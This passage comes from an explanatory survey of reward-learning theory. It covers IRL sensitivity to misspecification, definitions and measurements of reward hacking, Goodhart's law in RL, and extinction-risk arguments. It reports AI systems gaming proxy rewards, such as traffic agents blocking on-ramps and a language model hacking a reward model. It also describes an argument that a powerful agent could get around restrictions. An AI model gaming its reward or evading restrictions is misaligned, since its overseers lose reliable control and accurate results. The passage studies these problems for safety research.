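With this distance, Skalse and Abate could return to the nearly correct discount. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they prove that their earlier expectation fails in the worst case. However close the assumed discount is to the true one, no bound below 0.5 on the distance between the learned and true rewards can hold for every reward function. The same is true of the transition probabilities. (They describe 0.5 as nearly perpendicular. By their own formula, perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a big error.)

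Potential shaping causes the trouble with discounts, because it cancels only at the discount it was built for. Suppose the cart's true discount is 0.9 but the algorithm assumes 0.89. Shaping the delivery reward with Φ(B) = −100 and a discount of 0.89 gives −88 for moving from A to B, 100 for moving back and 11 for staying in B. The algorithm can't distinguish this reward from the plain one. But at a discount of 0.9, settling in B returns 11 and alternating returns 10.53, so the worse policy has the higher return.

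Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, which are unavoidable when data is limited. They show that no behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, suppose the driver cares very little about deliveries. With β = 1 and a reward of 0.001 per delivery, the driver moves from A 50.01% of the time, compared with 49.98% for a penalty of 0.001. The two rewards have opposite policy orderings, but telling the drivers apart would take an enormous amount of data.

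Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is "highly sensitive" to misspecification and that people should use it cautiously to learn preferences. This is right if the aim is a guarantee that covers every possible reward. But a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break such a guarantee, and the pairs here are unusual. One has rewards a hundred times larger than the delivery it encodes, and would need even larger ones if the two discounts were closer. The other describes someone with almost no preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and suggest that ruling out unlikely rewards might restore some guarantees.

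Some evidence from more ordinary cases is much more encouraging than the theorems. Chan and colleagues (2021) ran IRL with a range of models of human irrationality. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan's team confirmed that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also found that the errors shrink as the model improves.

### People who change their minds

The standard models assume exponential discounting, like the cart's factor of 0.9 per step. Behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the theory to people who discount this way in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

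In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than the 0 from going home. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

So hyperbolic discounting alone doesn't determine what someone will do. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person predicts that they wouldn't exercise, so they don't buy it. Skalse and Abate build a noisy model of each type. For the naive and sophisticated models, they show that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

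That ambiguity matters if a designer wants to correct for the person's impatience by optimizing the learned reward with exponential discounting. In almost any environment where episodes must end within a fixed number of steps, every reward has an alternative that would produce the same behaviour in the observed person but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is 0.5 in the gym example. A designer can avoid this problem by keeping the person's own discounting and behavioural model, but the system would then reproduce the skipped workouts.

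### Measuring the cost of not knowing

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object to the kind of test that the *Invariance* paper uses, which requires every reward that fits the data to be equivalent for the intended purpose. They argue that this condition is hard to check outside simple cases and doesn't show how bad a failure would be.

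They propose collecting all the rewards that fit the data and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across them. That error measures how uninformative the data is for the purpose. Suppose the cart's owner has narrowed the possibilities to deliveries and returned crates, and wants to know how much better it is to settle in B than never to leave A. The difference is 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second, so the safest answer is 0.5, which could be off by 0.5. If the owner instead compares alternating between A and B with never leaving A, the difference is 5.26 or 4.74, and the safest answer is 5, which could be off by 0.26. Both questions would fail the *Invariance* test, although the data is nearly enough to answer the second.

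Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm for comparing two policies in this way, with guarantees on how much data it needs. This is an improvement for anyone who must decide with the data at hand. But their method still assumes that the true reward is among those that fit, so a wrong behavioural model can still lead to wrong results unless the user allows for such errors when defining the set. They also limit rewards to between 0 and 1, because without some limit the worst case could be arbitrarily bad.

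### How far the theory reaches

Most of Skalse's results concern finite environments and unlimited data. The negative results are the most useful, because if unlimited data can't distinguish two reward functions, a small data set can't either. The positive results are weaker in practice because they don't indicate how much data is enough.

The work on behavioural models also doesn't closely match how developers train language models, which mostly learn by imitating text. When developers learn a reward, they often use human comparisons of responses, so the theorems on comparisons are the most relevant. For instance, if people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to the score of every response to that prompt changes neither the data nor which response is best.

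Skalse addressed this distance in a 2025 series of forum posts, *The Theoretical Foundations of Reward Learning*. He argued that imitation keeps a system close to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games might become slightly better than its teachers, but inventing new strategies takes something like reward optimization. He therefore expected that people would eventually give powerful systems a reward to pursue in open-ended settings, and he wanted proof that the method used to produce that reward is reliable. He thought a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" might be one to three years away with more researchers. He also said that the agenda does little for inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

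He gave two main reasons for concentrating on IRL: ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than human ratings, and the problem is hard enough to force progress on deeper questions. He also said that IRL may be workable if errors in the inferred reward are roughly proportional to errors in the behavioural model, and that researchers should probably give up on it if they are not. The 2024 theorems show that this proportionality fails for some rewards. It is still unknown whether it holds for the rewards people are likely to have, and Chan and colleagues' experiments are a reason not to give up yet.

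## 2022–2026: when optimizing a proxy reward makes things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy reward could make behaviour worse. Because training is hard to predict, they assumed nothing about the path it takes and simply compared policies in pairs. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

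J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. Two policies can still have equal returns under one function and different returns under the other. A *simplification* is a special case of unhackability in which the second function keeps every tie of the first, reverses no ranking and adds at least one new tie.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two order all policies identically, or if one is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and his co-authors wanted to know whether there are any other unhackable pairs.

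### The cleaning robot

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room it cleans. One proxy gives no reward for the kitchen, and another gives none for the kitchen or the bedroom.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
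| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable. If it scores one set of rooms above another, the gap is at least 1. The kitchen, which it leaves out, is worth only 1, so at worst the two sets tie under the true reward. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much under the true reward.

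Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences between rooms is just as sensitive to the exact rewards. If the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the other two rooms combined, and the same proxy becomes hackable.

### Why random policies change the answer

Now suppose the robot can clean a room with some probability, instead of always or never cleaning it. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.1, averages 0.1 on the proxy [1, 1, 0], while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0. On the true reward, the first robot averages 0.1 and the second gets 1. The proxy that was safe without randomness is now hackable, and it would still be hackable if the first robot cleaned the attic with probability 0.001.

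Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper applies to every finite environment. It shows that if a set of policies includes even a small region in which all the action probabilities can vary freely, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies the same way. The set of all policies includes such a region, so any two non-trivial reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable on it.

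The reason is that return is linear in visit counts. Suppose two policies tie on the proxy but not on the true reward, like doing nothing and cleaning the kitchen. Shifting the worse policy's visit counts slightly towards those of a policy with a higher proxy return breaks the tie in the worse policy's favor, and if the shift is small enough, that policy is still worse on the true reward. If no policy has a higher proxy return, shifting the better policy towards one with a lower proxy return has the same effect. So an unhackable pair must have exactly the same ties. Two linear functions with the same ties order policies either identically or in reverse, and a reversed pair is hackable.

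Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't prevent reward hacking, because those policies also fill a region of the space of policies. For example, a developer might consider only robots that score at least 1.9 out of 2 on the proxy [1, 1, 0]. One such robot always cleans the attic and kitchen and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time, for a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. Another always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, for a return of 2 on both. Moving from the first robot to the second raises the proxy return by 0.05 but lowers the true return by 0.95. Both robots are nearly deterministic, so ruling out very random policies doesn't help either.

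### Choosing from a finite list

Theorem 2 gives a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic ones. For every reward function, there is a non-trivial one that orders the policies differently but forms an unhackable pair with the original. One way to find it is to change the original gradually into its negative, which eventually reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so the reward function at the first new tie changes the ordering without reversing any ranking.

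*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, giving them equal returns makes the reward function trivial. The same is true of three robots that clean the attic with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 and do nothing else, because if any two have equal returns, all three do. The correction is minor, since most sets of policies meet the condition. For the same reason, a corollary in the 2022 paper, that a simplification exists for any two or more policies with different returns, is false for two policies.

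Simplifications are harder to find because they must keep existing ties. By Theorem 3, each independent tie removes one direction in which the reward function can change, and a non-trivial simplification exists if at least two directions remain. One is not enough because it only rescales the original function.

Skalse and colleagues tried this in a world with two states and two actions. It is the delivery cart's world with a discount factor of 0.5 and an equal chance of starting in A or B. The four deterministic policies have 24 possible orderings without ties, and reward functions can produce only 12 of them. The others are impossible because the average return of the two settling policies always equals three quarters of the return from staying put plus one quarter of the return from always moving. So no reward function can, for example, rank both settling policies above both of the others.

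In the table, the original reward is 4 for moving from A to B, 1 for moving back, 1 for staying in B and 0 for staying in A. The simplified reward changes the first two to 3 and 2.

| Policy | Return, original reward | Return, simplified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay put | 1 | 1 |
| Settle in B | 3.5 | 3 |
| Always move | 5 | 5 |

The two lowest-ranked policies can tie, but staying put can't tie with settling in B, because the constraint would then rank settling in A above staying put, reversing their order.

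These results are useful if a developer is choosing from a short list of policies. Theorem 1 is more relevant to training, which usually adjusts action probabilities continuously.

### What a hackable pair tells a developer

Skalse and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that any reward for a narrow task will be hackable if the true reward captures broad human values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

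They also call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour that training is unlikely to find. A robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward doesn't account for this. A hackable pair of reward functions may also never be hacked in practice. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

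The definition also doesn't account for the size of the damage. If policies can be random, the proxy [1, 1, 0.99] is hackable, but any loss to the owner from raising it is less than 0.01. Theorem 1 puts this proxy in the same class as one that rewards the robot for making a mess. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee for imperfect proxies, but it doesn't help a developer choose between them.

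### Starting from a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a rival definition of reward hacking that depends on a *base policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reward training. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the steps the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. They object that unhackability requires the proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward. Unhackability also allows potential shaping, but it is still far too demanding for most real proxies.

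The delivery cart shows how the two definitions differ. If the base policy alternates between A and B, the sensor reading equals the delivery reward at every step, so their correlation is 1. Optimizing the sensor reading still makes the cart settle in B and lowers its true return to 1, which is reward hacking. If the base policy instead leaves A only one time in a hundred and always comes straight back, the correlation is again 1, but the true return is only about 0.1, so settling in B is an improvement. Under the 2022 definition, the reward pair is hackable regardless of the base policy.

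So even a perfect correlation is no protection if training leads to steps that the base policy never takes, such as staying in B. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that takes this into account:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here r is the correlation, and both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit counts are from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy does things the base policy rarely did, and the bound doesn't apply if the new policy does things the base policy never did. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the bound guarantees a true improvement as long as χ² stays below about 2.8.

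This suggests subtracting a penalty based on χ² during training. Language model developers already use a penalty, but theirs compares action probabilities and can miss slow drift. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the base policy but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true return in four test environments (higher is better).

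| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up the highway and left other drivers stuck. The χ² penalty prevented this kind of failure in all four environments. But the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true return, which a developer normally can't measure. The researchers also chose environments where reward hacking was a known problem, so the results don't show how common it is.

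### How often more optimization backfires

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, including Skalse, tried to measure how optimizing a proxy reward can make things worse in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, optimizing a proxy first raises the true return and later lowers it.

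They generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended the other into it to make ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure, from a random policy to one that was optimal for the proxy. Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

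Under Theorem 1, nearly every proxy in this experiment is hackable, yet fewer than one in five showed the drop, which is good evidence that hackability overstates the danger. The figure shouldn't be applied to real systems, because developers don't choose their proxies at random and real environments are much larger.

The drop has a geometric explanation. Suppose a robot passes through an attic and a kitchen every day and decides whether to clean each one. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives 2 for the attic and −1 for the kitchen, perhaps to save water. The robot starts by cleaning each room half the time.

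| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attic reaches its limit | 100% | 25% | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |

The agent raises the proxy return fastest by gaining two points of attic cleaning for every point of kitchen cleaning it loses, which also helps the owner. Once the attic is always clean, the agent can raise the proxy return further only by neglecting the kitchen. In general, the possible visit counts form a shape with flat sides, and training changes direction when it reaches one. The new direction may lower the true return, especially if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is large.

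Karwowski and colleagues turn this into an early-stopping rule. The developer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin(θ) times the gain per unit available at the start. In the example, the angle is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 2.12. When the attic's visit count reaches its limit, the gain per unit drops from 2.24 to 1, so training stops at the best point.

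The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle, including ones for which further training would help. It also assumes that θ is an upper limit. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no early stopping.

### When a learned reward looks accurate

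Developers often judge a learned reward by its average error on data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri, Lang and colleagues, including Skalse, studied whether a low error keeps *regret* low. Regret is how far the trained policy's true return falls short of the best possible. They proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error, however small, some data distributions still allow high regret.

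Suppose the cart stays in B on 1% of the steps in its data, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives 2 instead of 0 for staying there. The average error is only 0.02. Under this reward, settling in B returns 19 and alternating returns 5.26, so training produces a cart that settles in B and makes one delivery. If stays in B were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the cart would behave just as badly.

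The positive half of the theorem limits how wrong any single reward can be when the data covers every step. If every step makes up at least 1% of the data and the average error is 0.001, no single reward can be wrong by more than 0.1. This helps little in large environments, where most possible steps are extremely rare or missing from the data.

### Goodhart's law at the extreme

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider a related hypothesis, that almost any goal given to an AI would lead to human extinction if the AI pursued it far enough. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, because it doesn't specify how much optimization would be needed or whether anyone could achieve it. They take no position on whether it is true, and ask what a mathematical model would need to include to test the usual argument for it.

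The argument has four steps:

1. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in physical terms.
2. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because humans depend on their environment.
4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent would fail. It could work through people, build other agents, break the restrictions or do something that nobody had foreseen.

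Each step implies a condition on the model. Human concepts can't be its basic building blocks, the agent must be able to take apart nearly anything, some outcomes must represent extinction, and there must be at least one way around restrictions. The model must also be a serious attempt to be accurate. For a rigorous analysis, experts would need to be able to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal.

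The delivery cart meets only the last of these requirements. A delivery is a basic action, the cart can't dismantle the shop, and nobody can die. The theorems in this section come from models simple enough to solve, and by these standards they provide little evidence about extinction. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be too complex to analyse. Since experiments might require building dangerous systems, they suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk.

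They show that each condition is separate from the others, but they don't prove that the combination is intractable. They accept that researchers might make progress by studying parts of the problem separately. The second step, for example, doesn't require a model of human values.

### From wrong rewards to wrong world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is the most direct recent use of the 2022 definition. It applies the definition to *world models*, which are an agent's models of how its actions change its surroundings. The paper keeps the reward fixed and compares two world models, which are exploitable if one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A. In a counterpart of Theorem 1, the paper proves that on any set of policies that contains a region, two non-trivial models are exploitable unless they order all the policies identically.

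The original proof doesn't carry over, because return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the two models must rank all policies there in the same order. The same argument works for reward functions, which gives a second proof of Theorem 1. Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models, and the paper gives a set of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order.

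The paper also addresses the complaint that the definition is too strict by ignoring small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most one percentage point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two models can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than 0.83 each way, out of a maximum return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 50 out of 100. This version is more useful to a developer than the original definition because it shows how accurate a model must be to plan a given distance ahead.

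Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to fix the proxy. Their method trains a policy on the proxy, uses human comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the reward. A few corrections may be enough. In the cart example, a single correction, subtracting 1 for each stay in B, turns the sensor reward into the delivery reward. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

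### A measured case in a language model

Reward hacking persists in newer systems. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and argue that large pretrained models can make these failures worse. Such anecdotes don't measure how much true reward a system loses.

Laidlaw and colleagues measured this in a language model in 2024, though the model was much weaker than today's. They trained it to score well on a small reward model and used a larger, more robust reward model as the true reward. The language model's true score was 16.37 before this training. It fell to 9.16 after training with no penalty, but rose to 16.81 with the usual penalty and 16.94 with the χ² penalty.

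Unpenalized training raised the language model's proxy return and lowered its true return, so the models before and after training are the kind of pair that the 2022 definition describes. But under Theorem 1 almost any imperfect reward model is hackable, so the theorem can't explain why the loss was this large or why a penalty turned it into a small gain. The bound based on correlation comes closer, since it predicts that staying near the original model should help. But the "true" reward here was another learned model, and the researchers didn't train directly on it because they found that the language model could hack it too with enough optimization.
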